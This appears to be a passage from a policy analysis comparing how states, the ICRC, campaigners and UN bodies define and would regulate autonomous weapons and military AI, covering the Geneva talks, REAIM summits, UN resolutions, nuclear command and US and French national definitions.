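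A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that a treaty should ban only the unacceptable systems. States can agree to ban weapons that none of them wants to defend. The protocol on blinding lasers is a fair precedent, because it lets armies keep their laser rangefinders. China argued that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and a government that expects to lose its air defences will not sign. On this view it doesn't matter that nobody has built an unacceptable system yet, since a weapon is easier to ban before anyone depends on it.

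This is a good argument for a narrow ban but a weak one for this particular list. A ban agreed in advance is useful if someone might otherwise build the weapon. One could keep the first two conditions, require only one of the other three, and exclude mines. The ban would then cover the circling munition that nobody can recall and a lethal autonomous weapon that rewrites its own targeting in the field, both of which some army might want. It would not cover the Phalanx, because its crew can shut it down. So a ban could be narrow and still prohibit something that existing law allows.

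Kania worried that a ban limited to the five conditions would be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise everything outside it. In the US view, those other weapons are already lawful unless a rule prohibits them, so a narrow ban would not change their legal status. It could still have a political effect, since a government could cite the treaty when critics objected to a weapon outside it. Kania also noted that a Chinese military dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

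### Russia's exclusion of munitions

Russia argued in 2018 that no true lethal autonomous weapons were in operation, and that highly automated systems already in service should not count. It also opposed discussing drones under this heading. It objected that a definition based on identifying and striking targets would include the existing automated systems, and would imply that people wanted to take back functions that machines sometimes perform better.

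In its 2024 submission, Russia proposed defining an autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. The phrase "other than ordnance" narrows the definition most. The definitions the Russian defence ministry used in 2018 also excluded munitions, and expressly excluded mines. Under the 2024 wording, a drone that hunts for radars, fires a missile at one and flies home could be an autonomous weapon. A Harpy that hunts for the same radars and dives on one would seem to be ordnance, and so fall outside the definition, even if it ran the same software.

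In another respect the definition is oddly wide. It includes support missions, so an uncrewed lorry that delivers fuel by itself seems to qualify, although it has no weapon and paragraph 25 would exclude it. But if "any involvement" includes launching the machine or giving it a mission, nothing would qualify.

Russia also rejects dividing these weapons into "bad" and "good" according to some states' political preferences. That is hard to reconcile with China's division into unacceptable and acceptable systems, so a narrow text that suited both governments would be difficult to write.

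### Wide class, few new duties

The 2023 draft articles reach a similar result by pairing a broad definition with narrow rules. They cover any system that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further operator input, which is close to paragraph 25. They prohibit designing such a system to target civilians, to invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. Other articles call for rigorous testing, legal reviews, training and understandable controls. Anyone relying on the autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence, which depends partly on the functions' likely performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Under Article 7, the articles neither create legal obligations nor permit departures from existing ones.

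The United States can accept a definition that includes the Phalanx because the system's owners would already be testing it and training its crews, so inclusion requires little more of them. Poland joined the sponsors of the articles in a May 2023 revision, and by 2025 there were eleven sponsors. States opposed to autonomous weapons gain little from the broad definition, however, because the articles prohibit only what the sponsors believe is already unlawful.

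### A definition the major powers will accept

The last argument for a narrow definition is that the main producers of autonomous weapons are more likely to join a treaty that uses one. If they refuse to join, the treaty binds only states that were unlikely to build many of these weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the US position as a fear that a formal treaty would hinder legitimate uses by the countries that complied. In 2024 the United States warned that efforts without all interested states would lead to "fragmentation". China's *Working paper* (2025) likewise calls the Convention the most appropriate forum for the subject. A definition that all the Convention's members accept may be the only one that will ever restrain the main producers' armies.

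The argument would be stronger if states had made commitments in return for a narrow scope. Russia proposed its own narrow definition in a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, but said in the same document that it saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions. The United States said that year that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. Only China offered a ban in exchange, and that ban would cover almost no weapons. Campaigners therefore have some reason to doubt that accepting a narrower scope would get them a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged the Group to keep a broad characterisation.

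Paragraph 25 is some evidence that the major powers will accept a broader definition than the ones they propose. It covers the Harpy, which Russia's wording seems to exclude, and it doesn't require a weapon to kill indiscriminately or be able to evolve. Neither Russia nor China blocked it. But the paragraph has no legal force, so accepting it didn't bind them to anything. Negotiators will learn more when they try to attach a duty to it.

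## The case for a wide definition of autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law requires a commander to judge, before an attack, whether the target is lawful and how much harm civilians are likely to suffer. Autonomous weapons make this difficult because the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, bases its case for a wide definition on this problem. The problem has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is, since a soldier who lays a landmine is in much the same position as one who launches a Harpy.

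The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins at activation, because that is when a person can last judge it. Lawyers disagree about this. If the ICRC is right, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Suppose an army sets a weapon to destroy a type of troop carrier and releases it over a district where people drive similar civilian vehicles. If those vehicles could foreseeably trigger a strike, the ICRC considers the launch itself an indiscriminate attack.

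A wide definition also works better when armies change how they use a weapon. The ICRC observes that most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of them. Armies could change these practices. They could move a naval gun from a ship to a city street without altering its software, and a treaty that exempted the gun as old technology would not cover it there. The ICRC cites mines as a warning. It calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and armies have used them far less carefully than naval guns.

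### The critical functions

The ICRC uses the term "critical functions" to separate the tasks that matter legally from those that don't, such as steering. At an expert meeting in March 2014, it described autonomous weapons as ones that can independently select and attack targets, and it listed the critical functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2015 it had grouped these functions under "select", which included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and "attack", which included neutralising, damaging and destroying them. In 2021 the ICRC replaced "attack" with "apply force to" and explained that, after a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile.

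The 2025 wording is "select and engage", where "engage" means to apply force. The weapons covered have hardly changed since 2014, but the explanation has shifted from the machine's independence to the user's ignorance of the target, which fits the legal argument better.

In the 2025 version, the sensors may measure heat, light, shape, speed or weight, among other things, so a mine that explodes under a footstep qualifies. The ICRC also counts sensor-fused shells like the SMArt 155, some loitering munitions, close-in guns like the Phalanx, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank. It leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also leaves out decision-support software, which some campaigners want new rules to cover.

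### Banning some systems and restricting the rest

Banning every weapon that a definition this wide covers would be unworkable, so supporters of the definition favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts all the others. The ICRC has recommended a version of this since 2021.

It would ban systems whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what the system will do, and systems that target people. For the rest, it proposes these limits:

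- Users may aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Users must limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many strikes they make.
- Users may activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person must be able to supervise them and switch them off, as far as that is feasible. Otherwise they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

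The ban on unpredictable systems could be the widest rule. The ICRC's clearest case is a weapon that goes on learning after launch, so that it applies force in ways its user didn't foresee. But the ICRC also says that systems incorporating machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. These include image recognisers that engineers trained and then froze. Nobody can fully explain how such a recogniser identifies a tank, though testers can measure how often it gets one wrong. The ICRC asks for prediction "with a reasonable degree of certainty". If measured error rates can satisfy that, the frozen recogniser might pass. If a user must also be able to explain each output, the rule would ban most new autonomous weapons that recognise targets from images. Drafters would have to specify whether error rates are enough.

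The Geneva elements also have two tiers. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, along with any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Other uses would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. The draft's prohibitions therefore mostly repeat existing ones, whereas the ICRC's would cover weapons that existing law does not expressly ban.

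### What the ICRC proposed in August 2026

Shortly before the Group's last session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised paragraph 25 of the July draft as "a workable and principled definition" and urged delegations not to narrow it. The praise is unsurprising because the paragraph, like the ICRC's own definition, is based on what a system does without human intervention. But the ICRC found the rules attached to the definition too weak, and it asked for two additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

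The proposed paragraph 35 bis would prohibit anyone from developing or using a system that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so a munition that targets tanks would remain lawful even though it kills their crews. Because the ban covers use as well as development, an army could not lawfully reprogram that munition to target infantry. Drafters would still have to decide some odd cases, such as the profile of a motorcycle, which is an object but rarely moves without a rider.

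The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier becomes protected on losing consciousness or trying to surrender, and there is no agreed way to surrender. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Civilians who take part in the fighting lose their protection only while they do so, and whether they count as taking part can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base stays protected if the theft is for personal gain but not if it is meant to help the enemy. A swarm that could not recognise these changes in status might leave no survivors, in breach of the rule against denying quarter.

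Some of this argument depends on what sensors and software can do, and both are improving. A machine can also wait longer than a soldier before firing, because it has no life to lose. The ICRC says only that lawful uses in realistic combat are "difficult to envisage". The surrender problem also remains when the target is a vehicle, because a tank crew can give up too, yet the ICRC would allow a weapon that recognises only the tank. Still, software has far less to interpret when identifying tanks than when identifying hostile people. I think that justifies different rules, though it is a difference of degree.

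The other addition, paragraph 36(b) bis, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under IHL an object can become a lawful target because of what it is (a tank), where it is (a hill), what the enemy is about to do with it (a bridge) or how the enemy is using it (a hotel full of troops). Only the first kind of status is fairly stable. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon activated while the bus was a lawful target might reach it after it had stopped being one. The restriction has a real military drawback, because many armies move troops and supplies in ordinary lorries, which autonomous weapons could no longer target. The December draft had limited use to "military objects", but the July draft did not, and the ICRC wanted the limit back.

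Delegations adopted neither addition and removed some of what the ICRC had called essential. Human Rights Watch said the final report dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

### The objection to "lethal"

The ICRC's definition does not contain the word "lethal". Rules that applied only to killing would cover less than IHL already does. Sub-paragraph B solves this problem for systems that can kill, but the words "loss of life" still seem to leave out systems that cannot. A small drone that recognised electrical transformers and short-circuited them could cut off a town's power, and whether it was "lethal" might depend on whether deaths caused by the blackout counted.

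Deleting "lethal" from the definition would not extend a sixth protocol to policing, because the Convention applies to armed conflict. A police drone that picked people out of a crowd and fired rubber bullets at them would fall outside the protocol under any definition. The ICRC worries that anti-personnel weapons built for war would end up with police forces, who under human rights law may use force only as a last resort. In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for references to human rights law. The Group instead narrowed its references from international law in general to IHL. Rules for the police would probably need a separate treaty or a different forum.

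### Other proposals for a treaty

Argentina and other states, mainly Latin American, submitted a draft Protocol VI to the Group in 2023. They left "lethal" out of its title and made meaningful human control the central requirement. Pakistan, which has called for a ban since 2013, also submitted a proposal for a legal instrument in 2023, but kept the word "lethal".

The treaty elements Human Rights Watch published in 2020 cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, so they exclude a drone whose pilot picks the target. They would ban systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would require states to keep meaningful human control over all other systems they cover. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems, and warns that the Group's focus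 on legal compliance could draw attention away from meaningful human control.

Human Rights Watch differs most from the ICRC in its test for the upper tier. The ICRC asks whether users can predict and explain a weapon's effects, which engineers can at least partly test. Human Rights Watch asks whether people have meaningful control, which is closer to the moral objection but harder to measure. Both organisations were willing to postpone their main demands. In September, Human Rights Watch told delegates that a ban on targeting people could wait for negotiations, and urged them to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

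### Weapons that armies already use

Some governments worry about what a wide definition would mean for weapons already in service. Its supporters can answer that a definition can cover a weapon without banning it. A Phalanx on a warship at sea would meet nearly all of the ICRC's limits, because it fires at missiles, away from civilians, while its crew can stop it. The Harpy targets military radars, which are military objectives by nature, but its owner would have to limit how long and how widely it searches and make sure it could disable itself.

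This answer does not work for every old weapon. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode may protect a city, and a tank's active protection system may fire in a street with people nearby. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, which, read literally, would forbid both uses. Drafters could exempt systems that fire only at incoming missiles and rockets, but the owners of such systems have good reason to want that exemption in writing before they accept the definition.

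A wide definition also gives more governments a reason to weaken the rules attached to it, because it covers more of their weapons. The Geneva text looks like an example, since it combines a broad characterization with mostly familiar prohibitions. Two tiers reduce this pressure by letting drafters apply the strictest rules to only a few systems, but some pressure remains because the lower tier's restrictions still affect weapons that the major powers own.

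### How much support there is

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the December 2024 vote as 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, which goes further than the Geneva report. In October 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

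These resolutions aren't binding, and voting for one doesn't endorse a particular definition. Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for Stop Killer Robots, gives a more useful count in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), listing 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Support was weaker among the 26 states most active at the March 2026 session, of which 13 favoured a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

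António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the November review conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

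Stop Killer Robots points to a way around them. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 parties, he convenes a negotiating conference that non-parties may attend. The 70 parties that say they are ready to negotiate on the Geneva text would be enough, if they were all willing to go ahead over American and Russian objections. The conference would have to decide whether it could adopt a protocol by majority vote.

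## The case for rules on all military AI instead of one class of weapon

Even the ICRC's wide definition leaves out most of what armies do with AI. It covers machines that apply force, but armies also use AI to sort intelligence, rank targets, plan supply routes and decide whom to promote. Some governments therefore want rules for military AI in general, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses.

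Suppose a program that recommends targets mistakes a doctor's phone for a commander's. An officer glances at the recommendation and approves the strike, and a pilot drops an ordinary guided bomb. The strike used no autonomous weapon, so paragraph 25 of the Geneva report doesn't apply. A duty to test the program and train the officer might have prevented the deaths.

Military AI can be dangerous even when it isn't used in an attack. If software wrongly classifies a neighbour's exercise as preparation for an invasion, a government may mobilise. Engineers can also adapt software for new uses. An image recogniser that sorts drone video for an analyst today could guide a munition next year, and a rule about weapons would apply only after the change.

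One set of rules for all military AI is hard to write because it has to suit both payroll software and missiles. The EU's AI Act handles this problem among civilian systems by sorting them according to use, but it exempts military systems, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the number at 47 later that month.

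The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a term that its ten measures do not break down into particular uses. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) apply the term to weapons, decision-support systems, software that combines intelligence and surveillance data, and systems for payroll and promotions. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the Declaration. Their commentary doesn't mention influence operations, though its account of AI includes purely digital tasks.

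Several of the measures would help in the case of the mistaken phone. States should train the people who use or approve an AI system to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without thinking. They should give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within them. Defence staff should be able to audit its data and design. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" applications, and armies should be able to shut down a system that does not work as intended.

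The requirement for well-defined uses is harder to apply to general-purpose language models. An officer could use the same chatbot to draft a memo and to summarise the intelligence on a target. An army could comply by approving the chatbot for some tasks and forbidding others, but it would have to check what its staff type.

The Declaration creates no legal obligations and prohibits no system. Steene and Jenks point out that the audit provision doesn't require a state to show anything to outsiders. Endorsing states do promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The Declaration also asks for "appropriate" testing, care by staff and safeguards, because the commentary wants precautions to increase with the consequences of failure. That is sensible for a text that covers both payroll and missiles, but it leaves each government to judge its own precautions.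 If a state tested a targeting program for only one afternoon, other states would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each of the three so far has produced a voluntary text.

The Call to Action from The Hague (REAIM, 2023) is the vaguest, and is addressed to companies and universities as well as states. Its supporters recognised that AI can "shape and impact decision making" and committed to keeping humans responsible for decisions. They invited states to develop national strategies and stressed that most AI development is civilian. That is one reason to have a forum that includes companies, since a disarmament treaty would bind them only indirectly, through their governments. According to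 GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), 57 states agreed to the text, including China and the United States.

The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, is much more specific about scope. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) lists the "high impact" uses that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The introduction also mentions surveillance and logistics. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

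REAIM's Pathways to Action, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, contains the most practical advice. It says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. Armies should keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents and give staff structured training before they use a system in operations. Governments should legally review AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, as their existing obligations require, and consider crisis-communication arrangements with each other. But the wording is often weak, as where states are to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

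The four texts differ in which uses they name.

| Text | Decision support | Intelligence and surveillance | Logistics | Information operations | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | In the commentary only | In the commentary only | No | No | No |
| Call to Action, 2023 | Only "decision making" in general | No | No | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes, for combat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
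| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All four texts cover military AI in general, so a use that a text does not name may still be within its scope. Naming a use, however, gives critics something to cite. A government that uses AI to spread false stories abroad can hardly deny that the Blueprint concerns it, but under the Pathways it could argue that the text was not written with information operations in mind.

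Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the declaration at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45, including France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Türkiye. RSIS (2026) noted that neither China nor the United States had endorsed the text and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

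The more practical advice probably does not explain why support fell. The Blueprint was much more specific than the Call to Action and still drew slightly more support. China had already declined the Blueprint in 2024. The United States changed president between the second and third summits, and the Pathways are hardly more demanding than the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote, so American policy had probably changed more than the texts had.

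### The General Assembly resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The first of their resolutions, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI, including stages long before anyone uses a system in war. It encourages states to address the opportunities and risks, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. In committee, 165 states voted for the draft and only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

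The resolution led to the Secretary-General's first report on military AI, in 2025, which set out states' views and the rules they had proposed. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the first, joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing it, according to the United Nations. The second resolution's main addition was three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. The sponsors described a gradual approach when they introduced the text and said they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

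Governments and non-governmental organisations held the exchanges on 15–17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. The opening session was meant to give participants a shared baseline, according to the agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Campaigners raised concerns that the Geneva weapons talks had largely set aside, including human rights, the subject of Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). The participants had no mandate to negotiate rules, and the disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the General Assembly that autumn.

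On 30 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. After two years, the resolutions have produced a report, a three-day meeting and a plan for more talks. Their great advantage over the REAIM texts is that nearly every government takes part. Even governments that voted no have stayed involved in related work. Russia and the United States helped fund a new centre on AI, peace and security at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, as did China, Britain and France. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the institute is also drafting guidelines for companies, and these too will be voluntary.

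### Nuclear launch decisions

States have come closer to a specific rule on AI in nuclear command than on any other military use of AI, but no definition of autonomous weapons covers this use well. A program that warns of incoming missiles is not a weapon, and a president who launches in response has chosen the targets, or at least approved a plan that lists them.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States put nearly the same words into the first version of the Political Declaration but left them out of the second. The Seoul Blueprint included them again. China did not sign the Blueprint, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), but two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly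 affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

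Several of these governments had therefore accepted a principle in their own statements and then declined to support it in a resolution. This may be partly because the resolution commits to eliminating nuclear weapons, which they resist for other reasons. They may also not want states without nuclear weapons to supervise their arsenals. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

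The Biden–Xi statement is easier to satisfy than the Seoul wording because it concerns only the decision itself. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a software-generated warning would still be making the decision, even if nobody had time to check the warning. The word "informing" in the Seoul text extends human involvement to the warning, but doesn't settle how much involvement is enough. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is spreading through early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

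### Wide scope and weak duties

So far the broad texts have contained weaker provisions than the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements would prohibit some systems and limit where, for how long and how often the others may strike. In the broad texts, states mostly agree to "consider", "encourage" and act "appropriately". None of these texts, including the Geneva report, is binding. However, a lawyer could turn the Geneva draft into treaty articles with modest changes, while the Pathways would need a complete rewrite.

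Rules on all military AI have to cover very different systems, and a limit on how long an attack can last makes no sense for a program that manages spare parts. The rules therefore have to be about procedures, such as testing, training and record-keeping. Governments can also sign a broad agreement without giving up a particular weapon.

The forum probably also affects how specific a text is. The Geneva group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument, while summit hosts want a statement that most of their guests will sign within two days. If the Convention's parties had asked the group to draft rules for targeting software, it might have produced something as specific as the weapons text.

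A broad agreement could also contain narrow rules. Like the Convention with its protocols, it could combine general duties to test and keep records with a strict rule on nuclear command and another on software that recommends targets. States could join the parts they accept. The nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint is a small example of a narrow rule within a broad agreement, although it is voluntary too.

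### Competition with a weapons treaty

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have reason to worry that the broad talks will take effort away from it. Ministries have few specialists in this field, and many of them would have to attend both sets of meetings. Governments could also use a voluntary declaration as evidence that they are already acting. In 2023, Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported objections from human rights experts and academics that the Call to Action was not legally binding and did not address weapons such as AI-guided drones. The United States gave critics some cause for suspicion by promoting the Political Declaration while opposing a binding instrument in Geneva.

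Supporters of the broad talks reply that the two tracks deal with different harms. Even a perfect weapons treaty would not have helped the doctor in the example above, and rules on targeting software would not restrain a Harpy. The Blueprint's supporters wanted the various initiatives to be "synergistic and complementary", and the Secretary-General's request for views covered uses other than autonomous weapons, which avoided duplicating the Geneva talks. But the tracks overlap, because the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts also apply to weapons, so a government could still present them as a substitute for a treaty.

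Little since 2023 suggests that the broad track has held the treaty back. The Geneva group agreed its characterization three months after the June exchanges. The two subjects also have similar support in the General Assembly, where the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons got 163 votes and the one on military AI got 171. The United States and Russia, which CNA named among the states behind the weak outcome in November, had also voted against the broad resolution in 2025, so they apparently weren't relying on it as an alternative to a treaty. Nobody can know how far the Geneva talks would have got without the broad track.

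The number of meetings is a burden for small delegations. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the June exchanges could lead to one consolidated forum for military AI and related issues, though it expects the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. A single forum would save diplomats time and make gaps between mandates less likely. But a government that objects to rules on one use of AI could then delay rules on the others, especially if the forum decided by consensus, as the Geneva group does. Supporters of a weapons treaty would therefore take a risk by moving their talks into such a forum before they had a treaty.

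## National definitions applied to the same weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons is probably at least two years away. Until then, each government decides for itself which of its weapons count as autonomous and what checks they need. The United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain have published definitions, but they disagree even about whether the Phalanx counts as autonomous. Companies that sell AI to armies have also begun to set limits on its use in their contracts.

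### The US directive

The United States defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The directive binds only the department's own staff, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it creates no duty towards other countries.

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. US policy therefore treats identification as part of selection, as the ICRC does. The Geneva text lists the two separately.

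Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means people can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They are still autonomous because they can attack without anyone stepping in.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides what to attack, the weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. The directive defines such a group much as the Geneva Chair did in September 2026.

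The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend it to do. A lock-on-after-launch missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will see only the targets the crew chose. The label would be harder to justify if the crew fired the same missile into an area full of other vehicles.

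The directive covers non-lethal force and force that doesn't involve a physical impact, so it reaches some weapons that the Geneva text may leave out. But it does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities;
- unarmed vehicles and aircraft;
- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser or a wire;
- mines;
- unexploded ordnance;
- anything that is not a weapon system.

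Because of the first exclusion, the directive would not cover a program that chose enemy networks and disabled them without supervision, whatever damage it did. The last exclusion leaves out software that only recommends targets.

### What the label triggers

The directive requires all the weapons it covers, autonomous and semi-autonomous, to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

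Three of the department's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Before development, they check that the design can keep each attack within the period and area the commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also check how the design deals with risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests, trained operators who can switch the weapon off, and software that engineers can change quickly if the weapon behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review it at both stages. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

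Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people).
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and select only materiel.
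4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

The second exemption fits the Phalanx almost exactly. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. In Geneva, the United States opposed a ban on such weapons, but its policy requires senior officials to review each one unless the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver.

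The exemptions depend on intended use, which partly addresses the ICRC's concern about armies moving naval guns into cities. A Phalanx that protects a base in a city keeps its exemption because defending a staffed base is an exempt use. Using the same gun to support an infantry advance would require a senior review, even if its software had not changed. The directive makes commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exemption without approval.

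### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (March 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 definitions are probably still in force.

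The order was a smaller change than it may sound. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI, told Breaking Defense that the department had already announced an update.

Outside experts disagree about how the Pentagon should change its definitions. The Washington think tank CSIS would widen them to include the "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller change, defining the existing categories more tightly because people routinely confuse them. Under the CSIS proposal, American policy would cover more software than the Geneva text does, and the senior officials would have far more to review.

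### France, the Netherlands and Britain

In 2021 an ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry divided lethal weapons with autonomy into two classes. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, including its rules for attacking targets, beyond the limits people set, and can act without a human commander assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon carries out tasks such as identifying and attacking targets within limits that a commander has set. The committee advised France to renounce the first class and said it could develop the second under certain conditions.

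The French committee's distinction depends on who sets a weapon's limits. A Harpy is partially autonomous under this definition because it attacks without human approval, but only radars of the types its crew listed. A Harpy that switched to attacking lorries mid-flight, without instructions from its crew, would be fully autonomous.

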